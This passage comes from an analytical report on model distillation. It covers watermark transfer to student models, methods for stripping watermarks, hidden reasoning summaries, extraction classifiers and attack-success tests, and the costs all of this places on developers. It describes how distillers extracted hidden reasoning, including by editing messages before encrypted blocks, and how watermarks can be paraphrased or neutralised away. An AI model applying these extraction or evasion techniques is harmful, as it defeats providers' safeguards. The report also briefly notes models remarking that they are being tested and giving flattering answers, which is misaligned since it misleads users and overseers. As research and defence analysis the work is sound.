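A provider can choose how many preceding tokens determine the lists, and this choice strongly affects what students inherit. Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on watermarked text and tested 30,000 tokens of the students' output. The average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the lists depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four. Pan and colleagues could not detect a green-list watermark that depended on three preceding tokens, even in a million tokens of a student's text.

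A short window gives the student fewer lists to learn and more examples of each. But it also makes the lists easier for a developer to work out, and it distorts the teacher's text more noticeably, because the same words keep following each other.

### Removing the trace

Further training on ordinary text weakens the watermark's trace without removing it. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student a second time on text written by people, the average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence that the student had been trained on watermarked text.

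Pan and colleagues tried to remove the trace deliberately. Their teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat, wrote 200,000 questions and answers with either a green-list watermark or SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbots. They then tested three methods on students trained from this text:

- Plain paraphrasing rewrites the teacher's text with another model before training.
- Targeted paraphrasing does the same but steers the paraphrasing model away from words that seem to be favoured.
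- Neutralisation leaves the training text alone and lowers the scores of those words whenever the finished student writes.

Targeted paraphrasing and neutralisation require an estimate of the secret lists. The developer gets this estimate by comparing the student's predictions before and after training, in many passages that end with the same token, such as "the". Changes that come from learning about the subject differ from passage to passage and mostly average out. The watermark depends only on the last few tokens, so its effect is the same each time and remains in the average.

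The table shows results for Llama-7B when the watermark depended on one preceding token. The p-values come from 30,000 tokens of the student's text. MT-Bench scores conversation, writing and reasoning out of 10, and the student scored 2.64 before training.

| Removal method | p-value, green list | p-value, SynthID-Text | MT-Bench, green list | MT-Bench, SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 3.99 | 4.24 |
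| Plain paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 0.45 | 2.94 | 2.84 |
| Neutralisation | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.02 | 4.12 |

Plain paraphrasing reduced the student's gain on MT-Bench by 44% and still left a clear trace of the green list. Targeted paraphrasing removed the traces of both watermarks but reduced the gain by 78% with the green list and 88% with SynthID-Text. A developer would probably lose less of the gain now, because the paraphrasing model, Dipper, dates from 2023 and current language models rewrite text much better.

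Neutralisation barely reduced the student's performance, but the green-list results suggest that it may have left a weak trace of the watermark, although Pan and colleagues conclude that it removes the watermark thoroughly. The p-value fell from 0.10 with 10,000 tokens to 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.01 with 30,000. If the trend continued, z would reach 4 at about 100,000 tokens, and Sander and colleagues tested six times that many. The developer could respond by making the correction stronger.

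Neutralisation also works only while the developer controls how the student generates text. The watermark's trace stays in the student's weights, so if the developer publishes them, the provider can test the model without the correction.

A developer may also hide the trace unintentionally by training a student on text from several teachers. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text with each of the two watermarks, the p-value rose from 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁹ for the green list and from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. Using more teachers with the same total amount of text made detection even harder, and the student's MT-Bench score stayed about the same.

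### Fingerprints aimed at the student

The green-list scheme treats all green tokens alike, although a student will learn some of them more readily than others. Xu and colleagues used the mathematics of antidistillation sampling to choose better. They replaced the downstream loss with the probability that a proxy model will write a green token, and asked which next token would raise that probability most if the proxy trained on it. After some simplification, the amount to add to a token's score is proportional to

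q × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q × L for a red one

Here q is the probability the proxy gives the token, and L is the total probability it gives to all green tokens. If a red token has a probability of 0.6 and two green tokens have 0.3 and 0.1, L is 0.4. The adjustments are −0.24, 0.18 and 0.06, so the more likely green token is raised three times as much as the other. A green token with a probability near zero is barely raised, whereas the ordinary scheme would raise it as much as any other green token.

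The calculation uses only the proxy's normal probabilities, so it takes one extra forward pass per token instead of the two that antidistillation sampling needs.

Xu and colleagues compared this fingerprint with the ordinary green list on GSM8K, using the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher as the antidistillation experiments. For each method, they fine-tuned 100 students on marked text and compared them with 100 trained on normal text. In the most realistic case, the provider could only query the student, did not know its training data and had used a different model as the proxy. At a threshold that flagged none of the 100 students trained on normal text, the test detected 55% of students trained on fingerprinted text and 24% of those trained on green-list text.

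No false alarms among 100 students is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. A bigger problem is that the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20 points, to 67% with the fingerprint and 66% with the green list. A provider would have to accept that loss to catch little more than half of the students.

These results look much worse than Sander and colleagues' for several reasons. Solutions to school arithmetic problems allow less choice of words than general answers do. The students were also trained on less text, at most about 4 million tokens, for one pass instead of three. Xu and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which probably weakens the watermark signal the students inherit. When Sander and colleagues used a similar method, the p-value rose from 10⁻³² to 10⁻¹¹.

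Xu and colleagues suggest that a provider could limit the loss of quality by marking only its responses to suspicious requests. The developer would then train on a mixture of marked and normal text, and Xu and colleagues found that both methods became less effective as the share of marked text fell.

*TextSeal* (2026) reports better results for another watermark designed to survive distillation. The students trained only on solutions to problems they could not already solve, and the test detected all three watermarks in them, with p-values far below 0.01. The test required the students' weights, which a rival that sells access to a model is unlikely to share.

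### A planted phrase

Ma and colleagues, whose rewritten traces made students less accurate, also used rewriting to plant a watermark that can be detected without counting tokens. They told the rewriting model to keep the reasoning and answer intact and to insert an arbitrary statement, such as "x137 = 666", inconspicuously. The statement appeared in 10% of the traces. To test a suspected student, the provider prompts it with the first half of the statement and checks whether it produces the second half.

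The table compares this method with three others on GSM8K. The detection columns show the percentage of trials that correctly identified a distilled student with 5 and 20 queries, and the last column shows the highest false-alarm rate among the three students.

| Method | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase added by rewriting | 91.0 | 100, 100 | 55, 99 | 98, 100 | 0, 2 |
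| Phrase inserted directly | 88.8 | 77, 100 | 27, 52 | 84, 100 | 0, 2 |
| Fixed choice of synonyms | 88.8 | 94, 100 | 95, 100 | 99, 100 | 80, 100 |
| Green list | 71.2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 39, 88 | 0, 1 |

Rewriting by a larger model again improved on the normal teacher's score of 88.8%. The synonym method is useless as evidence because it flagged almost every student that had not been trained on watermarked text.

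This comparison puts the green-list test at a disadvantage because twenty answers of 200 tokens each contain only 4,000 tokens. In a sample that small, a student with 27% green tokens would reach a z of just 2.9, which is why Sander and colleagues used thousands of queries. Testing for the planted phrase still takes far fewer queries, and a student that answers "666" to "x137 =" is easier to explain to a court than a small excess of certain words.

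A planted phrase is vulnerable because it is visible. Ma and colleagues tried to remove it by deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign and, separately, by paraphrasing the traces. The phrase remained detectable each time, and the students lost between 27 and 57 points of accuracy. But deleting the text around every equals sign destroys most mathematical working. A developer could instead ask a language model to delete any statement unrelated to the question, which Ma and colleagues did not test. This should remove "x137 = 666" and leave the working intact.

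They did test phrases that look less arbitrary, including one that teaches the student to name "Canada Goose" as its teacher. These worked about as well, except that the smaller Llama student did not reliably learn to say that it was distilled. With any planted phrase, some paying customers also see an irrelevant or false statement. If the provider hides its reasoning traces, it would have to put the phrase in the summary or the answer, where customers are more likely to notice it.

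A teacher can also train a student by grading its attempts instead of writing solutions for it. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) hides a mark in the grades, so that the student gradually adopts certain answer formats and problem-solving methods. The mark weakened but remained detectable after continued training, and deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it further.

### What a watermark costs readers

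The green list reduces accuracy by making some unlikely tokens more likely. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a watermark developed at Google DeepMind that mostly avoids this by changing how the software randomly chooses tokens.

In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates from the teacher's normal next-token distribution. The secret key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and ties are broken at random. The full version starts with more candidates and runs several rounds, with new numbers in each. If the teacher gives a single token all the probability, the candidates are identical and the watermark changes nothing. Averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps its normal probability. A detector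 with the key checks whether the chosen tokens have more 1s than chance would produce.

Dathathri and colleagues tested the method on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down with and without the watermark. In a separate study, people who compared answers side by side did not see a difference in quality either.

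This is the largest test in this field of whether a technique makes responses worse for users, and judging by its results, a noticeable overall decline is unlikely. But most users never rate a response, and an average over all kinds of requests could hide a small decline in one kind, such as difficult mathematics.

Anthropic has since adopted a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests, but gives no figures. It adds that code and factual passages contain less of the watermark because they leave the model fewer choices. The writer John Gruber, in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), considers it unacceptable for a tool to give up any clarity or meaning to embed hidden clues.

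A watermark that readers cannot notice may also transfer weakly to student models. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, SynthID-Text left a weaker trace than the green list, and when it depended on two preceding tokens, they could not detect it in a million tokens of the student's text. Anthropic says only that Claude's version uses "a few words that come before". If that means two or more, the watermark may identify Claude's text well but reveal little about models trained on it. However, Sander and colleagues found that another watermark of this family transferred at least as well as the green list, so watermarks that readers don't notice do not always leave a weak trace.

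### Acting on a positive result

A watermark barely affects the student's ability, at least when it is mild enough for users to accept. The phrase that Ma and colleagues planted changed students' accuracy by no more than 1.2 points. Xu and colleagues found that even a strong fingerprint did negligible harm when the proxy and the student were the same model, but the ordinary green list harmed students more as it became stronger.

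Sander and colleagues also report no significant harm from watermarking, but their experiment was a poor test. Training on normal text raised the student's average on four benchmarks only from 15.7% to 15.8%, so there was almost no gain for watermarking to reduce. On MMLU, normal text raised the score from 28.4% to 33.6%, and fully watermarked text raised it to 31.0%. A student trained on text that was half watermarked scored 35.0%, higher than with normal text, which suggests the differences are mostly noise.

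The developer therefore has a working student model whether or not the provider detects the watermark. To benefit from the watermark, the provider has to suspect a particular model, get enough access to test it, and then close accounts, sue or persuade a regulator to act.

A positive result also does not prove that the developer queried the teacher. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, and people publish text written by Claude on websites that other companies collect for training. A student could pick up a trace of the watermark from those pages, particularly if they make up much of its training data. Claude's watermark carries no information about the customer, so it cannot identify the account the text came from. Using a separate key for suspicious accounts would give better evidence of deliberate copying, because text marked with that key should rarely appear elsewhere.

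## What AI companies report from deployed systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have confirmed that they show customers summaries instead of full reasoning traces. There is much less public evidence that any provider alters word choice or rewrites reasoning to harm student models, partly because a provider that did so would have good reason not to disclose it.

### How summaries became normal

When OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning and showed users a summary written by a model. In its announcement, OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason, along with user experience and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Monitoring works best if the company doesn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show users reasoning without that training. It therefore had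 some reason to hide it even if it had no competitors.

In January 2025, DeepSeek's chat service displayed R1's reasoning as the model wrote it, and the model's licence allowed anyone to train other models on the output. For a few months, American companies also showed more of their models' reasoning. In February, OpenAI made the summaries for its o3-mini model more detailed, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning visible. Google was already showing developers the raw reasoning of its experimental Gemini models.

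In May 2025, Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries, and Anthropic began to summarise long traces with the release of Claude 4. Anthropic said at the time that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need summarising, so users still saw most traces in full.

R1's reasoning traces remain public, and Zhang and colleagues used them to train the model that rebuilt GPT-5 mini's reasoning. Hiding a newer model's traces therefore mainly protects the skills in which that model is better than R1 and other models with public reasoning.

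### What users see in late 2026

OpenAI shows only summaries of its models' reasoning, according to 日本時事新聞. Anthropic encrypts Claude's thinking blocks, which contain the full reasoning, and cites distillation as the reason. Customers can still get summaries from Claude, as Javaheri and colleagues did for their 2026 experiments. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Gemini's internal traces as "typically summarized" before they reach users.

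Open-weight developers, who let people download their models, cannot hide reasoning in this way. A reasoning trace consists of ordinary tokens, so anyone who runs the model on their own computers can read all of it. This applies to DeepSeek's open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss. An open-weight developer could show only summaries in its own chat service, but a rival could download the model and generate full traces.

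### Keeping the full trace hidden

A summary gives little protection if customers can also obtain the trace it summarizes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* and the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues both show that outsiders extracted hidden traces from several providers' models in 2026.

OpenAI has since trained its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. It also runs classifiers (models that sort text into categories) on requests and responses. Anthropic has introduced a two-stage classifier for the same purpose. Both companies have published figures on how well their new measures work, but they measured different things.

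### Anthropic's count of extracted reasoning

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The narrower claim is safer to rely on because a distiller who gets no reasoning can still collect answers, code and records of the commands a model ran.

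This figure's main strength is that it describes real traffic, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers found a method that its classifiers miss, the count would fall even though those distillers were still getting traces.

The count may also have fallen because distillers who met more resistance on Anthropic's service sent more requests through other platforms. 日本時事新聞 describes the reduction as applying to Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eight months earlier, described networks of fake accounts that spread their requests across the company's own service and other companies' cloud platforms.

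The effect of a cut also depends on how much reasoning distillers were collecting before it. Suppose a developer had been collecting a billion reasoning tokens, with an average of 5,000 tokens per trace. A 90% cut would leave 20,000 traces, and a 99% cut would leave 2,000. Ding and colleagues trained their students on about 17,000 traces, and Li, Cao and colleagues raised a student's mathematics score by 9.6 points with only 4,618. In this example, the low end of Anthropic's range would leave enough traces for a useful round of fine-tuning, but the high end might not.

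### OpenAI's test attacks

OpenAI's figures, published in November 2026, come from an internal test. Six AI models acted as attackers, adapting their approach to the target's responses. They had only the information available to an outside user. The success rate is the share of attacks that obtained protected reasoning, averaged across the six attackers.

OpenAI tested attacks meant to extract the reasoning behind the model's answer to an earlier prompt, and attacks meant to extract its reasoning about the current prompt. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the success rates, show the average number of attacks needed to collect 10,000 traces if each success produced one.

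| Reasoning sought | Success rate, GPT-6 Astra | Success rate, GPT-6.2 Astra | Attacks per 10,000 traces, GPT-6 Astra | Attacks per 10,000 traces, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt | 54.0% | 0.2% | 18,500 | 5,000,000 |
| Current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% | 43,700 | 1,100,000 |

A distiller can choose which kind of attack to use, so the headline fall from 54.0% to 0.2% overstates the protection. The most successful kind used to work 54.0% of the time, and the most successful kind now works 0.9% of the time, a reduction by a factor of about 60 rather than 270.

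GPT-6.2 Astra is also a newer model than GPT-6 Astra, so the test cannot separate the effect of the new safeguards from that of other changes. The figures for GPT-6 Astra describe the protections it had at launch in September. OpenAI has started to apply some of the improvements to that model too, so it should now be harder to attack than the table suggests.

An attack success rate of 0.9% could still be worthwhile for a distiller. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to another Chinese company, MiniMax, so 1.1 million attacks is possible. But one attack may require several requests, and a long series of failures makes an account easier to find. OpenAI closes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to 日本時事新聞.

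The calculation also assumes that every attack has the same chance of success. If the six attackers had made equal numbers of attempts on the current prompt and five of them had always failed, the sixth would have succeeded 5.4% of the time. A real distiller would copy the sixth attacker's method and might collect traces much faster than the average implies until OpenAI noticed. The highest success rate of any single method would therefore be more informative than the average.

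### Why neither figure measures the student

Anthropic counted tokens and OpenAI counted successful attacks. Neither figure comes from training a student model on the reasoning that still leaks out, so neither measures how well that model would perform.

A student model's ability probably does not rise in proportion to the number of leaked reasoning traces it trains on. The first few thousand traces may teach it to plan and check its work, while the next hundred thousand add much less. Cutting the number of leaked traces by 90% could then remove far less than 90% of the benefit. The benefit would also depend on which traces leak, since a student learns more from a thousand solutions to problems it cannot solve than from a thousand it could have written itself.

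Even if reasoning traces were completely hidden, the developer would still have the summaries and answers. In the companies' own tests, students trained with summaries came within about 10 points of those trained on full traces. The developer could also try to reconstruct the missing reasoning. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Moonshot had attempted this with Claude's traces.

Some uses of a teacher model don't require its reasoning, so hiding its reasoning traces doesn't prevent them. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against written criteria, which provides the rewards for reinforcement learning. Other distillers used Claude to produce large numbers of new tasks for a student model to practise on. OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers to use its models to grade, rank or select data for building a competing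 model, but OpenAI still has to detect customers who break this contractual rule.

To measure the effect of new safeguards directly, researchers would give an attacker the same number of accounts and requests under the old safeguards and then under the new ones. They would train copies of the same student model on everything collected in each case. The difference between the students' scores would show how much protection the new safeguards added, including any benefit from summaries and grading.

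### Confirmed defences that change the text

Google has come closer than other AI companies to confirming that it deliberately makes its outputs worse training data. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the company uses "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance". The statement is in the present tense and refers to Google's own services, so it describes current practice rather than planned research.

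But Google does not name the technique or report any scores for student models. It could be changing word choice, rewriting reasoning, or giving shorter answers to suspicious accounts. It could also be summarising reasoning, since students usually learn less from summaries than from full traces. The phrase "real-time" suggests a response to particular requests, which fits summarisation less well because Gemini's summaries are a normal part of the service, but one phrase is weak evidence.

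The same report describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain Gemini's full reasoning. Google says its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and "lowered the risk of this particular attack". That wording is vague enough that some of the attempts may have succeeded, and it does not show that a student model trained on the responses performed any worse.

Anthropic was more explicit, writing in February 2026 that it was developing product, API and model-level safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. Antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting have almost exactly the same aim. However, the safeguards were still in development, and "model-level" could also mean training Claude to refuse certain requests.

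The measures Anthropic announced in October fit the product and interface parts of that plan. According to 日本時事新聞, they detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. They are not evidence that Anthropic changes the wording of Claude's answers to harm student models. Anthropic's February statement also mentions "behavioral fingerprinting", which means recognising patterns in customers' requests, not marking Claude's text.

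### Watermarks in use

Google and Anthropic both watermark text from their deployed models using versions of SynthID-Text, which shows that a watermark can run on a large commercial service. Both companies introduced their watermarks for reasons other than preventing distillation, so these deployments are not evidence that either company uses them for that purpose.

The companies could still test a suspected student model for these watermarks, since the pattern is already in the text. Whether the test would find anything depends on the watermark's settings. Neither Google's February account of its distillation defences nor Anthropic's mentions such a test. Anthropic identified DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as distillers from network addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies, all of which is evidence about the customer rather than the student model.

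### Advice to alter answers in secret

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised American AI companies to alter their models' responses when they suspect malicious distillation. According to MeriTalk, this is one of three steps the agencies want companies to take immediately, along with improving detection and sharing more intelligence.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies suggest reducing the depth of the reasoning, using a different but correct line of reasoning, or varying the style. They advise against telling the account holder, who could then move to another account. But safety researchers and outside evaluators should know when a provider has changed what they receive.

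Reducing depth is the best supported of these suggestions, because deleting steps from traces seriously harmed student models in several experiments. A developer could easily undo variations in style by rewriting the text, and a student could learn from a different correct solution as well as from the original. The agencies may hope that a mixture of methods will hinder the student, but none of the experiments described earlier tested that idea on its own.

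The advice is not evidence that any company follows it. But it makes the companies' silence harder to interpret, because a provider that followed it would not disclose which accounts received altered answers and might not disclose the practice at all.

### Indirect evidence

LocoreMind's *Security Deep Dive*, an unsigned analysis of the source code of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, provides some indirect evidence about Anthropic. It describes three measures against distillation: planting false information in tool definitions, summarising the intermediate reasoning, and obscuring part of the program's output. Tool definitions tell a model which external programs it can call and how, so a student model trained on records containing false definitions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

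LocoreMind reports that all three measures are switched off in the public version of the code and work only in Anthropic's internal builds. If the analysis is right, Anthropic's engineers have written software to spoil training data. That would be consistent with the company's February statement, but the code may never have run on a customer's request.

Outside researchers could look for altered answers by sending the same difficult questions from an ordinary account and from a group of accounts that behaves like a distiller. If the group's answers were consistently shorter or had more gaps, the provider would probably be treating it differently. The researchers would have to repeat the test many times, because a model's answers vary anyway, and they would need the provider's permission to avoid breaking its terms. Finding no difference would not show that the provider leaves distillers'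 answers unaltered, because its detector might have missed the accounts.

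## What users and developers lose

When a provider hides reasoning traces, people who read them lose things that benchmark accuracy doesn't measure. Most of the evidence about these losses comes from users' complaints and providers' instructions for developers.

### What people use a full trace for

Developers mostly read a trace when an answer is wrong. Suppose a shop's assistant refuses a refund for a coat returned after 20 days, although the shop allows 30. The full trace might show that the model applied the 14-day rule for sale items, or that it counted from the order date instead of the delivery date. The developer would fix the first mistake by clarifying the policy document and the second by clarifying the model's instructions. A summary such as "I checked the return against the policy and it was too late" fits both mistakes, so the developer has to guess which fix is needed.

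An auditor who reviews the refusal months later needs the same detail. Outside researchers may instead read thousands of traces to count, for example, how often they contain a remark that the model is probably being tested. If a summariser drops such remarks as irrelevant to the task, the count will be too low.

Traces also help people supervise agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. O'Shei objected in November 2026 that reasoning, though not completely reliable, is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Someone who can read it may stop the agent before it deletes something, instead of finding out afterwards from its actions.

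### The dispute over Gemini

Google's switch from showing Gemini's reasoning traces to showing summaries in May 2025 angered many users of AI Studio, its website for developers. Ji_LingXuan called the change a "fundamental downgrade" in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, and received 107 likes. One user had read the traces to see where Gemini misunderstood a request, and then reworded the request. Another had used them to confirm that Gemini was following custom instructions, and cancelled a subscription after the change. A user who wrote in Chinese reported that the reasoning often disappeared altogether.

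Some users had also found the traces more candid than the answers. One complained that Gemini's answers flattered people, while its traces pointed out the flaws in their work.

Another user in *Massive Regression* reported that the summaries were often wrong because the smaller model that wrote them misread the main model's reasoning. A wrong summary could be worse than none, since a developer might try to fix a mistake that Gemini never made. Customers can't check how often the summaries are wrong without seeing the hidden trace.

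Google's staff conceded in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth people needed to debug prompts. The longest reply was from Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind (VentureBeat, *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*), who called the summaries "purely cosmetic" because Gemini still reasoned in full before answering. Kilpatrick said that very few users of the Gemini app read its reasoning, and that summaries were an improvement for programmers using the API, which had not returned raw reasoning for months. Kilpatrick accepted that developers had good uses for raw reasoning and called its return to AI Studio "something we can explore".

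A second product manager wrote in *Massive Regression* that Google had weighed the pros and cons, promised developers earlier notice of changes, and asked for help improving the summaries. Kilpatrick did not mention distillation, although one user had already guessed it was the real reason.

The thread shows what some developers used traces for, but not how common those uses were, because people who were happy with summaries had little reason to post. Kilpatrick's point about the app may also be right, since most of its users are not debugging anything.

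### Can a trace be trusted?

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw traces. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, wrote 30 pages while solving a simple planning problem. Kambhampati also doubts that a trace reliably shows how the model reached its answer. A summary may be easier to follow, but he questions how well it reflects what the model did.

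This is an expert's opinion rather than the result of a user test, and it applies to some uses more than others. The shop's developer only needs a hint about where to look, and can test it by correcting the policy document and asking again. An auditor has more reason to worry, because the trace may be the only available explanation of a decision that someone has already acted on. Summaries do not solve this problem, because they keep whatever is misleading in the trace and may add errors.

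### When a program edits the conversation

Hiding traces also restricts how developers build software. A program that uses a model through an API often has to resend the whole conversation with each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* explains that the resent conversation includes the model's earlier reasoning, which OpenAI returns in encrypted form. Developers store this reasoning and send it back without being able to read it.

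Distillers found a way to exploit this arrangement. According to Anthropic's customer help page *Preserved thinking*, editing the messages before an encrypted block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic and OpenAI now tie each block to the conversation that produced it.

Ordinary programs edit conversations too. For example, a coding agent might read a long error log at the end of step 5. At step 30, the developer's program replaces the log with a one-line note to save space. Because the edit comes before the reasoning from steps 6 to 30, GPT-6.2 loses all 25 steps of it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that answers can then get worse and that the model may use more tokens to repeat earlier work. 日本時事新聞 points out that the extra work also makes the wait longer.

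The developer could leave the log in and pay to send it with every request. OpenAI also offers its own tool that shortens a conversation while keeping the later reasoning. Using this tool takes less effort than redesigning the program, but makes it harder to switch providers.

Anthropic's rule applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. A request with an edited history returns an error unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because it can significantly increase the number of output tokens. People who use Claude's own apps don't have to change anything.

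Deleting private information has also become more awkward. If a developer removes a password that a customer typed into a conversation, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide says to remove all the reasoning that came after it too, so Claude continues without that reasoning. A developer who could read the reasoning might need to delete only the lines that repeat the password.

Switching models can have a similar effect. Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning, so a program that passes a task from Fable to Opus loses that reasoning until it switches back. The API drops the reasoning blocks without returning an error, so a developer who doesn't check for dropped blocks may not know why the answers got worse.

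One advantage of these rules for developers is that requests are cheaper and faster when the start of a conversation stays the same, because the provider can reuse its earlier processing. Developers lose nothing if their program already only adds to the conversation, but they may need to change it substantially if it constantly trims old messages.

### Paying for text nobody sees

Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* explains that newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default, and that developers who want a summary have to request it. Anthropic charges for the reasoning tokens either way. If a response uses 10,000 tokens for reasoning and 500 for the answer, about 95% of the output charge is for text the customer can't read in full.

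The hidden reasoning that customers pay for still improves the answer, but one user of the Gemini forum objected that customers could no longer verify the number of tokens on their bills. Claude's hidden reasoning also counts towards the maximum length of a response, so a long trace can use up the limit before the answer is finished, and the developer can't see what took the space.

### False alarms

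许 reports that Anthropic's classifier for attempts to extract reasoning wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At a rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly block 1,000 of every million legitimate requests.

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that a legitimate customer may therefore pay without getting a response. The sums are small. At five cents a request and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one million legitimate requests would cost $50,000, including $50 for the 1,000 blocked by mistake.

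The interruption from a wrongful block can matter more than the charge for the request, especially for agents. If an agent makes 200 requests to finish a task and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one block is about 18%. This assumes the requests are independent, which they probably aren't. Some customers' work may resemble extraction and trigger the classifier repeatedly, so a few customers may be blocked often even if the average rate is low.

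Most of a classifier's blocks can be mistakes even when its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose it wrongly blocks 1,000 of a million legitimate requests. If distillers send 10,000 requests and the classifier catches 9,000, one block in ten is a mistake. If they send only 500 and it catches 450, more than two thirds of the blocks are mistakes. OpenAI's account of its safeguards gives no false-alarm rate, according to 日本時事新聞.

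A false accusation against a whole account would be much more serious than a blocked request. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes an anonymous post of 24 November on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The poster said that Anthropic had given their company 24 hours to prove it was not distilling Claude. The poster denied that the company trained any models, and suspected that the accusation resulted from automated tests the company ran whenever it changed its AI settings.

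The story is plausible because such tests send many similar requests and save the answers, as a distiller would. But the writer did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later. Several people who replied suspected a stolen access key, in which case Anthropic might have detected real distillation and blamed the key's owner. In another unconfirmed report, a user wrote that Anthropic had flagged an agent for "reasoning extraction" while the agent was working on tax forms.

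KIberblick advises companies to use separate keys for tests and live products, keep records of what each program sends, and have a second provider ready. These are sensible precautions anyway, but they mean innocent customers have to prepare evidence in case a provider suspects them. Anthropic's 0.1% figure is about requests, so it doesn't measure how often the company wrongly accuses an account.

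### What users gain from summaries

For someone who only wants to know roughly what a model did, a summary saves time and leaves the answer alone.

Hiding a model's reasoning can also protect private information. A trace may repeat a customer's address or a confidential document, and a developer might share the conversation in a bug report without noticing. Encryption keeps the reasoning unreadable in the shared copy. On four recent models, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic also prevents Claude from using the reasoning if someone sends it from an unrelated account. Summarizing the reasoning adds little protection, since a summary could repeat the same address.

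Many people on the Gemini forum asked for a switch between summaries and full traces. If everyone had the switch, distillers could use it too, which would defeat the purpose of hiding traces. A provider could instead give full traces only to customers it knows. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, tells customers who want the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team. It also says that the first few lines of the summarised reasoning are more detailed, which helps people improve their prompts.

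### Do people find altered traces useful?

There is less evidence about how people react to altered traces than about how they react to summaries. The best evidence is a small comparison by Ding and colleagues, in which readers mostly found reordered traces about as informative as the originals. In a talk on Savani and colleagues' method, antidistillation sampling, Zico Kolter described its traces as mostly reasonable, with a few strange insertions. At the setting that produced those traces, the teacher's accuracy was about 80%, and the student's fell from 62% to about 45%. Kolter helped develop the method, so his impression can't replace ratings from independent readers.

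Neither kind of evidence shows whether an altered trace helps someone do a job. Researchers have mostly relied on scores from language models, which are a poor substitute for testing traces with people. These scores don't capture the fatigue that can make a person give up on a long, badly organised trace, or the consequences for a person who trusts a bad explanation.

A high average quality score can also hide a few very bad traces. If a grader gives 95 traces 5 out of 5 and gives the other five, which contain nonsense, 1 out of 5, the average is 4.8. A customer who sees one of those five may stop trusting the product, even though its answers are correct.

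A more useful study would give developers a set of wrong answers whose causes the researchers already know. Each developer would randomly receive the normal trace, an altered trace, a summary or only the answer. The researchers would measure how often developers found the cause, how long they took, and how often they were confident about the wrong cause. The study could also test Kambhampati's view that summaries are easier to understand than raw traces.

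### Who bears the costs

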